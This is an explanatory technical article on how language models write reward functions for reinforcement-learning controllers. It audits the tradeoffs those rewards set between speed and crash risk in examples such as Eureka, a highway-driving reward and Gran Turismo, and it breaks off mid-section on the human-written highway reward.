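# Tradeoffs nobody chose in control objectives written by language models

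## How a language model comes to set a controller's objective

Reinforcement learning trains software to control something, such as a car or a robot arm, by trial and error. Each time the software acts, a formula called the *reward function* returns a number, and over many attempts the software shifts towards actions that bring in a larger total. Training produces a *policy*, a learned rule that picks an action in each situation. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Since 2023, language models have done a growing share of this work. A person types "drive safely and efficiently", and a model returns a formula containing numbers that the person did not specify.

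### One number, several goals

Take a car on a motorway. Its reward will often be a *weighted sum*: a few measurements (the *reward terms*), each multiplied by a *weight* that sets how much it counts, all added up. Let $v$ be the speed in metres per second, and let $c$ be 1 in the second when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. A very simple reward per second is

$$R = 0.02\,v - 100\,c$$

A policy that holds 30 m/s for 100 seconds earns 60 points, and one that holds 25 m/s earns 50. If a crash subtracts 100 points and has no other effect on the score, the faster policy has the higher expected score as long as the extra speed adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of a crash, since 0.10 × 100 = 10. Nobody typed in that limit; it follows from the weights on speed and crashes. It is an *exchange rate*, the amount of one good that the reward function trades for a unit of another. "Drive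 safely and efficiently" is compatible with a crash penalty of 100 or 1,000, but the larger penalty lowers the limit to one percentage point. With no crash term at all, added risk never reduces the faster policy's score.

Any single-number reward sets tradeoffs, though they are easiest to see in a weighted sum. Every drive gets one total, so for any two drives either one scores higher or they tie, however different they are in speed and danger. Where the formula is smooth, the exchange rate between two quantities $x$ and $y$ is the ratio of the slopes, $(\partial R/\partial x)/(\partial R/\partial y)$. This ratio is constant in a weighted sum but can change from one situation to the next in a curved formula. A team that writes a reward therefore fixes a tradeoff even if it never discusses one. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes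 the same difficulty for a humanoid robot told to push a heavy object, where one number must cover walking, balancing, making contact and pushing smoothly.

Some reward terms don't affect the tradeoff. In potential-based shaping, the designer rewards the learner for reaching a more promising state and subtracts the same amount for going back. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) notes that this technique is theoretically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Such a term speeds up learning without affecting how much crash risk the car should accept.

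### Three uses of a language model

A *reward writer* is a language model that writes reward functions as program code. It writes the code before or between training runs, and the code then runs millions of times without the model. In a restricted version, *Language to Rewards* (2023), engineers supply the reward terms and the model only sets their parameters. One advantage of code is that people can read it, which *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) calls an audit trail. The paper also warns that a reward that produces good performance may still miss the intended objective.

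A *reward scorer* rates individual actions or outcomes, and its ratings serve as the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) traces this use to work by Kwon and others in 2023, where a prompt described the desired behaviour and the model's responses to what the agent did became the agent's reward signal. Querying a large model at every time step takes so much computation that *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it prohibitive. Later systems therefore ask a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to rate or compare stretches of behaviour, and train a smaller reward model on its answers. A scorer provides no formula to inspect, so anyone who wants to know its exchange rate between goals has to infer it from many ratings.

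The remaining use is to let the language model make the decision itself, such as whether to brake, turn left or send a nurse to a particular patient. Su and colleagues insist on separating this use from reward writing. The distinction matters here because only a model used as a writer or scorer sets an objective for another system to learn. A driving model that brakes early may give crashes a high weight, overestimate the chance of one, or misjudge the distance to the car ahead, and the braking looks the same in each case. A reward function keeps the weight on crashes separate from the estimate of their likelihood. The behavior of language models as drivers or dispatchers is therefore only indirect evidence of what they might write into a reward, and someone still has to check what they actually write.

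Some arrangements fall in between. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a vision-language model steers learning without writing the reward. It suggests actions at chosen moments of training, and a coefficient sets how strongly those suggestions influence the policy.

### The Eureka loop

Most current reward writers descend from Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023. It works as follows.

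1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the program can observe and do, and some general tips on writing rewards. It returns 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy under each candidate that runs without errors.
3. The program grades every policy with a *fitness function* that comes with the benchmark, such as distance covered or success at opening a cabinet. It also logs the value of each reward term at intervals during training.
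4. The program takes the candidate with the highest fitness, puts its code and a summary of the log into the next prompt, and asks for 16 improved versions.

Each search ran for five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task. Over 29 simulated robot tasks the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83%. (In a side experiment, people's written comments took the place of the automatic report.)

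The reward trains the policy, and the fitness function is the *selection metric* that determines which reward is kept. The search looks for the reward $R$ that maximises $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces in the simulated world $M$, and $F$ is the fitness. A tradeoff inside $R$ affects the score only through the behaviour it produces. If $F$ ignores a side effect, the search does not select for rewards that weigh it well. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a model likewise writes a reward for a four-legged robot, and a fixed outside program trains a new policy on that reward, then grades the walking by a separate measure that does not change.

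The Eureka paper prints example reward code for a robot hand turning an object. The final line adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a fingertip-distance term, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed. The benchmark's descriptions of its object-turning tasks contain only the goal of spinning the object to a target orientation, so GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the speed limit. The penalty is zero up to a spinning speed of 0.5. Above that, it equals $\exp(-5(\omega - 0.5))$, where $\omega$ is the spinning speed, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The policy loses about 0.2 points per step when the object spins just over the threshold, but only about 0.001 when it spins at 1.5.

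### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The loop is still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 published methods as settings of one common loop and compares six of them on 21 robot-control tasks. It reports that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. Much of the apparent refinement therefore consists of changing how the reward trades one term against another in response to a score.

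In some newer systems, the language model no longer sets the final weights by itself. Liu and colleagues keep a pool of reusable reward terms and give each one a weight that combines the model's estimate of its relevance with a measure of how closely the term's value tracked task performance during training. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses a language model to draft the terms, then sets weights and thresholds by Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses past trials to choose which values to try next. A strange weight in either system may therefore have little to do with the language model.

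The method for selecting among candidates has changed more. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka, guided by numerical feedback, produced a humanoid that threw a package to deliver it, although the instruction was to push it while maintaining contact. In their replacement, RDA, a vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks and uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1. The candidate with the highest average score is selected. On four whole-body tasks, a separate model's ratings of how well behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.47 under Eureka to 0.70 under RDA, but the success rate was slightly lower. RDA repairs one tradeoff but introduces another, because the average weights all subtasks equally and the model decides how to divide the instruction. A concern split into three subtasks therefore counts three times as much as one left whole.

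LEARN-Opt, the system of Cardenoso and Caarls, has the model derive the performance metrics as well as the objective from a written description of the system and its goal. Because the same kind of model produces both, a consideration missing from one could easily be missing from the other. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) goes further and withholds the task description. A model drafts rewards under ten assigned personas, knowing only which observations and actions the code may use, and a vision-language model picks winners by comparing clips in a tournament with chess-style pairings. *WATERFALL* acknowledges that these visual judgements depend on what the vision-language model absorbed in pretraining, and that one behaviour can fit several objectives. Without a stated goal, the model has to rely on those priors instead.

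As a result, people now do less of the work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent builds a detector that tells a robot whether it has fastened a zip tie. People provide only a few minutes of example successes and failures, plus targets for accuracy and speed. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes agents that now revise training code and whole experiments as well as the reward. It recommends leaving all of these open to revision but keeping the measurements used to judge the result stable. Otherwise, one edit can change both the robot's behaviour and the standard for assessing it.

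### Five places where a tradeoff can enter

A tradeoff that nobody requested can come from the wording of the prompt, the simulator code shown to the model, the model's tendencies, the arithmetic that combines the signals, or the selection metric. These five sources are easy to confuse because their effects all appear as numbers in the same program or as odd behavior in the same policy.

*The prompt* includes stock instructions as well as the task sentence. One of Eureka's tips, meant to help training, is that if a reward component is much larger than the others, "you must re-scale its value to a proper range". For the motorway car, following this tip would mean shrinking a crash penalty of 1,000 because it is much larger than the speed term. Another tip recommends exponential transformations, which probably explains why the spinning penalty has an exponential, but not why the exponential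 runs the wrong way. The task sentence can also be wrong. For a benchmark task named DoorCloseInward, the supplied text is an instruction to open a closed door.

*The simulator code* limits what a reward can include. Eureka's prompt allows only inputs that the simulator already defines. If a driving simulator has no variable for passenger discomfort or the distance to a cyclist, neither can appear directly in the reward, and we can't tell from their absence whether the model would have included them.

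*The model's own habits* determine the choices that the prompt and the code leave open. For example, a model might favor round weights, or add a smoothness term whether or not the task calls for one. Su and colleagues expect different models, or one model under different prompts, to produce substantially different rewards from identical instructions. They present this as a research problem and report no measurements.

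*The arithmetic* can change a tradeoff even when every weight stays the same. If speed enters the motorway formula in kilometres per hour and the 0.02 is kept, the extra crash risk that the formula allows rises from 10 percentage points to 36. A curved term can change the tradeoff within a single task. The rotation term in Eureka's hand example has the form $\exp(-30d)$, where $d$ is the remaining error, so a small correction close to the target earns about 20 times as much as the same correction at $d = 0.1$. Multiplying terms can stop a high value of one from making up for a zero in another. After its humanoid shoved the package with its torso, RDA rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only in proportion to contact by both hands. With one hand off the package, forward progress earns nothing at any speed, whereas if the terms were added, a fast enough push could make up for the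 missing hand.

*The selection metric* shapes the outcome even if every draft is sensible. Eureka's fitness function for the running humanoid measures only progress. Suppose a model wrote 16 rewards for this task with random stability weights. If stability slows the robot, the winner will tend to have a low one, and a reader who sees only the winner may conclude that the model's rewards generally put little weight on balance. People also make unexplained choices when they write metrics. In the benchmark task of pushing two blocks to their goals, the fitness function gives half credit when only the left block arrives and none when only the right one does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that a benchmark's reward can be flawed even when no language model is involved. Simple scripted controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well on humanoid walking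 and crawling as the learned policies.

The same paper has a case that is much harder to classify. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The generated reward may have penalized force too lightly. The benchmark's reward, which does contain contact-force terms, may have penalized it too little to prevent a high score. Or training may have produced a spike that neither formula covered. A high score and an alarming video are not enough to tell which of these happened.

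### Silent defaults, and what would pin one on the model

A *silent default* is a term, omission, threshold, weight or formula shape that affects a tradeoff and that no person asked for. A potential-based shaping term is not a silent default, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and so does not affect a tradeoff. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka for real robots, adds an instruction to make motion stable and smooth, so including a smoothness term is not a silent default there. The weight on that term may well be one, because the instruction does not specify how much speed to give up for smoothness.

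The definition does not specify where the default came from. Attributing it to the language model takes further evidence, which most published experiments were not designed to provide. They usually report the best reward from a search, which has already been chosen using the selection metric. The evidence should come from all the first drafts, written before any training result has come back. There should be many of them, because a weight that appears in one draft out of sixteen is an accident of sampling rather than a habit of the model. Cardenoso and Caarls found that reward generation varies so much between runs that the average candidate fails.

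The remaining checks vary one source at a time. Rewording the task and removing the standard tips shows what the prompt contributed. Adding a missing variable to the simulator code shows whether the model left out a term only because the variable was unavailable, and renaming existing variables shows whether a suggestive name prompted a term. Converting every term to common units and calculating the exchange rate between terms from the whole formula, rather than from the weights alone, accounts for the effect of the arithmetic. If the same bias still appears in unselected drafts after these checks, the model is the most likely source.

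Testing a second model on identical inputs makes the case stronger. If its drafts favor a different tradeoff, the task alone did not determine the choice. If they favor the same one, the two models may share a habit, or the task may push any competent author toward it, and rewards that people wrote from the same materials would help to tell which. Few studies of reward-design loops compare models this way. Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 but reported task performance, not how the tradeoffs differed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used Claude Opus 5 to write every reward and lists the effect of changing the model among the things it did not test.

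A controller's behaviour alone is weak evidence of what its reward favours. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward function can give very different results when only the learning algorithm's settings change. A policy that drives fast may have learned from a reward that favours speed, or its training may have stopped before it learned to slow down. When a language model writes the reward as code, researchers can check the code. When the model scores outcomes instead, the nearest equivalent is to show it pairs of outcomes that differ by known amounts in speed and risk, and record the point at which its ratings switch from favouring the faster outcome to favouring the safer one.

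## Listing what the model put in and left out

An audit of a generated reward starts with a table that has a row for every term, threshold, weight and formula shape, and for anything a reasonable person would expect to find but doesn't. The auditor then marks where each item came from. Some items answer the instruction directly, some match a number or phrase in the prompt or the simulator, so the model may have copied them, and the model supplied the rest.

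### A highway reward, row by row

*Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes a reward function short enough to check by hand. The system runs much the same loop as Eureka, but for highway-env, an open-source simulator of motorway driving. GPT-4 wrote the rewards at first, then mostly Claude 3 Haiku, and between rounds the model received feedback that included results such as the collision rate. According to the task description, the car should "reach a high speed while avoiding collisions with neighbouring vehicles", and driving on the right is also rewarded.

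A figure in the paper shows one revision of one reward. Judging by the order of the lines, the older version has constants of 5.0 for crashes, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for lane position. It has an extra factor of (1 − crashed) and takes the minimum of three terms. The newer version changes the constants to 10.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and sums the terms with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For speed, the code includes a band from 20 to 30 m/s that earns the full score and a formula centred on 25 m/s. The formula may replace the band, making 25 m/s the single best speed, or work alongside it, making every speed in the band equally good, but in both cases the car gains nothing by going faster than 25 m/s.

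| Item | In the code | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Crash term | present | requested |
| Crash constant | 5.0, then 10.0 | model |
| Extra factor (1 − crashed) | present, then dropped | model |
| Speed term | present | requested |
| Speed band | 20 to 30 m/s | matches a simulator default |
| Speed target | 25 m/s | matches the car's starting speed |
| Reward for exceeding 25 m/s | none | model, against the request for high speed |
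| Speed constant | 0.5, then 0.8 | model |
| Lane term | present | requested |
| Lane constant | 0.3, then 0.2 | model |
| How the terms combine | minimum, then 0.6/0.2/0.2 sum | model |
| Following distance, comfort | no term of their own | not requested, left out |
| A crash ends the drive | outside the reward | simulator |

The last row belongs in the table even though it isn't part of the reward. When a crash ends the drive, the car also loses the reward it would have received afterwards, so the crash constant alone understates the penalty.

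The speed numbers are the hardest to trace to a source. By default, highway-env rewards speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and starts the car at 25, but Han and colleagues do not state whether the model saw those settings. It could also have learned them in pretraining, since the simulator is public. Han and colleagues argue that varying the traffic density and number of lanes kept the model from relying only on existing data, but neither change alters the speed range. A better test would change the default range to 15–35 m/s and the starting speed to 22, then check whether the speeds in new drafts change to match.

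The clearest silent default in the table is the lack of an incentive to drive faster than 25. The simulated road has a speed limit of 30, and the human-written reward keeps increasing until the car reaches that speed. Copying might explain where the 25 came from, but it doesn't justify leaving out the incentive above it.

Han and colleagues' task description repeats highway-env's documentation word for word, including its summary of what the human-written reward rewards. The model therefore had a description of the reward its own was later compared with, but not the weights. In the human version, speed has a weight of 0.4 across its 10 m/s range and lane position has 0.1, so moving from the far left lane to the far right adds as much reward as driving 2.5 m/s faster within that range. In the generated sum, speed and lane position have 0.2 each, assuming the weights are in the same order as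 the terms. If both scores run from 0 to 1, lane position counts four times as much relative to speed as it did in the human version, although nobody asked for that change.

### Can speed make up for poor safety?

The change from a minimum to a sum matters more than any of the constants. Suppose each term runs from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). Car A scores 0.3 for safety and 1 for both speed and lane, while car B scores 0.5 on all three. With a minimum, car A gets 0.3 and car B gets 0.5, so car B wins. With a sum that weights safety at 0.6 and speed and lane at 0.2 each, car A gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.58 and car B gets 0.5, so car A wins.

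Under the minimum, the lowest score sets the reward, so no amount of speed makes up for poor safety. An extra 0.3 of speed always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety under the sum. The sum still partly protects safety, because a fall in safety from 1 to 0 lowers the reward by 0.6, while speed and lane together can add at most 0.4.

Taking the minimum lets a preference for the right-hand lane cancel the benefit of speed as completely as a safety problem can, though nothing in the prompt calls for this. A perfectly safe car with a lane score of 0.3 gets 0.3 however fast it drives. The minimum's protection also applies only within one time step. Training adds up the scores from all the steps, so a policy can still make up for one terrible second with many fast ones. The next section calculates how much crash risk this allows.

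The revision doubles the crash constant, but it also drops the minimum and the (1 − crashed) factor, both of which limited how much speed could raise the score. The larger constant alone therefore doesn't show that the model had become more cautious. The revision also shows little about the model's own tendencies, because it isn't a first draft.

### What the 22% measures

Han and colleagues trained the policies for 20,000 steps, using learning settings already tuned for the human-written reward, which if anything favours the human version. They tested in three traffic conditions, from three lanes with light traffic to four lanes with dense traffic, with 100 scenarios in each. The first generated rewards did worse than the human-written one, but after five rounds the generated rewards had a 22% higher success rate, averaged over the three conditions.

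A run counts as a success if the car doesn't collide in 40 decision frames, which is 40 seconds at highway-env's default of one decision per second. A car that covers 800 metres at 20 m/s therefore counts the same as one that covers 1,200 at 30 m/s. Han and colleagues report the success rate and the number of safe frames, but no speeds. The printed reward gives no credit for exceeding 25 m/s and the human one does, so some or perhaps all of the gain could come from slower driving. Many people would accept that trade, but the instruction asked for high speed, and the study doesn't show how much speed, if any, the car lost. Han and colleagues don't specify whether they also used this measure to pick the winning reward in each round. If they did, the search would have favoured slow driving however the model wrote its first drafts.

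Any comparison should give the baseline, a human-written reward, its own row. Han and colleagues describe it as the work of experts, but the simulator's developers write on highway-env's *Rewards* page that choosing a reward that produces realistic driving is a problem they "do not address in this project", and that they kept theirs as simple as they could. Beating this reward is useful, but it doesn't show that a model-written reward would beat one an expert had designed to balance speed against safety.

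### Two hundred racing rewards

The highway figure shows one reward before and after one revision. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. (This is a different Ma from the one behind Eureka.) They asked GPT-4o for rewards that would train a car in Gran Turismo 7 to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They ran the search ten times, with four rounds each, and sorted 200 of the resulting rewards by the kinds of term they contained. The ten most common kinds are listed below.

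| Kind of term | Share of rewards |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100% |
| Staying within the track | 100% |
| Forward progress | 100% |
| Smooth driving | 91% |
| Clean overtaking | 59% |
| Gaining places | 58.5% |
| Staying near the centreline | 55% |
| Bonus for finishing | 15.5% |
| Closing the gap to the car ahead | 8.5% |
| Penalty for overtaking off the track | 3.5% |

The middle of the table shows why one sample isn't enough. An auditor who read a single reward would have a 41.5% chance of finding no term for gaining places, and might conclude that the model had ignored the instruction to win. An auditor whose draft included one would conclude the opposite. Rare terms take far more drafts to find, and an auditor would need about 85 independent drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing a penalty for off-track overtaking. Absence is also hard to establish. If a term appears in none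 of 16 drafts, the size of one Eureka batch, the model might still include it up to 17% of the time.

These 200 rewards aren't independent, though. Each search produced 20 of them over four rounds, and later rounds started from an earlier winner, a researcher's written feedback, and a request to limit changes. If rewards from the same search were nearly identical, the sample would be closer to ten independent drafts than 200, and the standard error on the 55% figure would be about 16 percentage points instead of 3.5. The published table pools all four rounds, so it mixes the model's initial habits with its responses to feedback.

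The prompt also explains some of the pattern. It includes the game designers' definition of out of bounds, which makes a term for staying on the track an obvious choice. Its instruction to "Keep the complexity and number of components to a minimum" may be why some terms are missing.

A missing category can also matter less than it seems. Only 3.5% of the rewards single out overtaking off the track, but all of them discourage leaving it, so an illegal pass still has a cost. Every reward also pays for forward progress, and a car that makes more progress than its rivals will eventually pass them. Conversely, a term that is present may not do what its label suggests. The human-written reward for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, tries to work out who caused a collision and makes the penalty grow with the square of the difference in velocity. A generated reward with a flat penalty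 for any contact would fall into the same category, although it sets a very different price on a hard crash. Smooth driving is a loose category too. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues write that the model only occasionally produced penalties for steering smoothness, which is hard to square with 91% unless the category includes other kinds of jerky movement. (Smoothness terms come up again with robots, where they can be missing.)

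The most interesting addition is the centreline term, which nobody asked for. GT Sophy's reward has no term for staying near the centre, and position on the track is at best a means to driving well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how rewarding a means can go wrong even when the reward is small. In its main example, the agent earns a very large reward $M$ for reaching the real goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the agent also gets a small reward for a stepping stone on the way, a policy can average $M/20$ by staying there, which beats going on to the goal. A racing reward has other terms that encourage the car to move forward, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues don't report a car that got stuck like this. Still, the example is a good reason for an auditor to mark means separately from ends.

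A list of a reward's terms doesn't show how the reward trades them off. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted only the weights, the generated rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one the system had produced, so the rewards had nearly the same terms and differed mostly in their weights. GPT-4o had chosen the weights while writing the code, and the researchers took no special care to tune them. When they retrained two poor performers with adjusted weights, one finished in better places but had more collisions than the near-perfect correlation would suggest, so two rewards can agree on most driving and still lead to different tradeoffs in the most important moments.

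### The price of a missing term

Leaving a quantity out of a reward gives it zero weight. If comfort appears nowhere in the formula $R$, then $\partial R/\partial(\text{comfort})$ is zero, and the policy will give up any amount of comfort for the smallest increase in $R$.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people want more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward includes only $J$ of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible level $b_k$. If the reward always increases with the attributes it includes, and optimization settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends up at $b_k$. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that could increase an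 included attribute and raise the reward, so optimization would not have stopped there.

In one example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about four things (ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), but the reward covers only two. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below where it started.

Omitting an attribute from an objective doesn't inevitably cause harm in every setting, and the conditions matter for an audit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem guarantees arbitrarily large harm under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* accepts the first theorem but objects to this one. The harm may not occur if the omitted attribute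 can't fall below a certain level. The theorem also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though omissions can plainly do damage there too.

Neth gives an example with two goods, $x$ and $y$, whose total value is $x + y$. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing a reward that counts only $x$ leads to about $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2), even though the reward ignored $y$. Neth therefore proposes a condition that compares the outcome with the present. Optimization will eventually leave things worse than they are now if some omitted good is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the current state. An auditor can ask whether this condition holds for each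 good the reward omits.

The highway reward has no term for following distance. The developers of highway-env deliberately left it out of their own version too, because a car that follows too closely risks a crash if the one in front brakes, so the crash term already penalizes tailgating indirectly. But the reward gives no weight to the fright that tailgating causes other drivers when no crash follows. The crash term protects comfort less, since a policy could brake hard and change lanes abruptly all day without a collision.

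Neither theorem describes exactly what happens in a training run. Both concern where optimization ends up in the long run, while Han and colleagues stopped after 20,000 steps. The theorems also assume a reward that always increases with whatever it mentions, but the printed highway reward stops increasing with speed at 25 m/s or below. Above that point, the policy gains no reward by sacrificing comfort or anything else for more speed, so the cap limits those sacrifices even though it conflicts with the request for high speed.

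Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding every unmentioned attribute constant would prevent the damage, as long as the reward values the mentioned ones correctly. They also consider updating the reward as circumstances change, so that it covers whatever currently matters most. Neth points out that both remedies require people to measure the attributes they left out, often because those attributes were hard to measure. But a simulator can easily log some omitted attributes, such as braking force and the gap to the car ahead. Comparing those logs before and after training shows which omissions the policy has exploited.

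## Calculating how much risk a reward accepts for speed

When a car crashes, it receives the crash penalty and loses the reward it would have gone on to earn. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a test that counts both. The test uses a few lines of arithmetic to calculate the highest chance of a crash that a reward formula accepts.

### The indifference point

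The test compares three drives. In one the car arrives, in another it does something safe such as staying parked, and in the last it drives well until it crashes halfway. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive. Now imagine a gamble that ends in success with probability $p$ and in the crash otherwise. The *indifference point* is the $p$ at which the gamble and the safe option have the same expected total:

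$$G(\text{safe}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{safe}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

If the real chance of success is higher than $p$, the gamble scores better than playing safe, so the largest crash risk the reward accepts is $1-p$. In an example from Knox and colleagues, crashing totals −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. This gives $p$ = 5/20 = 0.25, so the reward favours setting out as long as fewer than three in four trips would end in a crash. If crashing scores higher than the safe option, $p$ is negative, and the reward favours even a certain crash.

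To compare the result with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

For the example above, with a 1 km route, that is 0.83 km per crash.

### What people's own driving rewards accept

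Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail, writing to the researchers for missing information, and could run the test on nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which real-world safety standards don't cover.)

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre travelled and subtracts 0.00002 points for total crash damage, so wrecking the car lowers the score as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crash halfway along a 1 km route scores 501 and a parked car scores 0.

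The two rewards that passed this first check were still very lenient about crashes. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for hitting a pedestrian or obstacle at $v$ metres per second, which is more than 2,300 points at its average speed. But the route is only 40 metres long, and a car that waits out the time limit scores about 89 points less than one that arrives. Driving and waiting therefore score equally when the chance of arriving without a crash is 0.96, which is about one crash per kilometre. For the other reward, which is for crossing intersections, the equivalent figure is one crash every 0.11 km.

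All nine rewards accept driving as dangerous as that of a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. Even LeTS-Drive's reward accepts a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, and police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator would count. But these problems are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

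These numbers probably reflect how people wrote the rewards. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes this method as common. A team can adjust a reward this way without working out how much crash risk it accepts.

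Three driving papers from 2025 suggest that lenient rewards are still in use. The figures here count only the terms for arriving and crashing, and assume that a parked car scores zero and that a crash prevents arrival. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, so driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as the crash risk is below 67%. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which puts the limits at 71% and 63%. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for arriving and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, which puts the limit at 57%. However, that simulation lets a car continue after a collision,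 and a car that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. The first two rewards have other terms that would change their figures, and three papers are too few to show how common lenient rewards are.

### The generated highway reward

The same test works on the revised highway reward that a language model wrote for Han and colleagues. Let $c$ be 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise, $v$ its speed in metres per second, and $\ell$ the number of lanes between it and the rightmost lane. If the formula centred on 25 m/s replaces the older speed band, each frame earns

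$$R = 0.6\,e^{-10c} + 0.2\,e^{-0.8|v-25|} + 0.2\,e^{-0.2\ell}$$

Stopping on a motorway isn't safe, so the safe option here is to drive at 20 m/s. Assume the car stays in the right-hand lane for 40 one-second frames and never crashes at 20 m/s. Assume also that if it crashes at 25 m/s, it does so after 20 frames and the drive ends. All frames count equally.

| Drive | Reward per frame | Frames | Total |
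|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, no crash | 1.000 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 m/s, no crash | 0.804 | 40 | 32.1 |
| 25 m/s, crash halfway | 1.000 | 20 | 20 |

The indifference point is $p$ = (32.1 − 20)/(40 − 20), or about 0.61. The reward therefore accepts a crash risk of up to 39%, or about one crash every 2 km, to cover 1,000 metres in 40 seconds instead of 800. The frame in which the car crashes earns 0.4, but including it changes $p$ by only about 0.01. If the older band still applies, 20 and 25 m/s earn the same score, and the reward accepts no extra risk to go faster.

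The crash term accounts for very little of the reward lost in a crash. Its constant is 10, but $e^{-5}$ is already only 0.007, so using 10 instead of 5 lowers the reward for a crash by just 0.004 points. A crash lowers the reward by 0.6 points in the frame where it happens, and the other 20 or so points are lost because the simulator ends the drive. If the drive continued and each collision affected the reward in only one frame, the car could crash 13 times at 25 m/s and still outscore the safe drive at 20 m/s.

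The 0.6 does help in another way. The car earns it in every frame until it crashes, so ending the drive early loses a lot of reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can distort tasks that may end early, because they favour longer episodes. Here a longer episode is one without a crash, so the distortion favours safety. Without the 0.6 term, the accepted crash risk would be 98%.

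The calculation also runs backwards, from a risk someone is willing to accept to the penalty it requires. Suppose the code subtracted a one-off penalty $P$ for a crash. For an accepted risk of $q$,

$$P = \frac{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{safe})}{q} - \big(G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})\big)$$

A tolerance of 1% requires a penalty of 7.85/0.01 − 20, or about 765. Even that penalty allows a crash about every 100 km. Knox and colleagues' comparison implies that the drunk teenage driver crashes about once every 2,000 km, and matching that rate would require a penalty of roughly 15,700. A model is unlikely to write a penalty that large if its prompt includes Eureka's standard advice to re-scale any component much larger than the others.

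### The human-written reward for the same road

The human-written reward for this road needs the same test, because a crash risk of 39% sounds reckless and an auditor might blame the language model for it. The source code of highway-env sets weights of −1 for a collision, 0.4 for speed (from 20 to 30 m/s) and 0.1 for the right-hand lane. The code then rescales the sum so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. A frame in the right-hand lane therefore earns 0.733 at 20 m/s, 0.867 at 25 m/s and 1 at 30 m/s.

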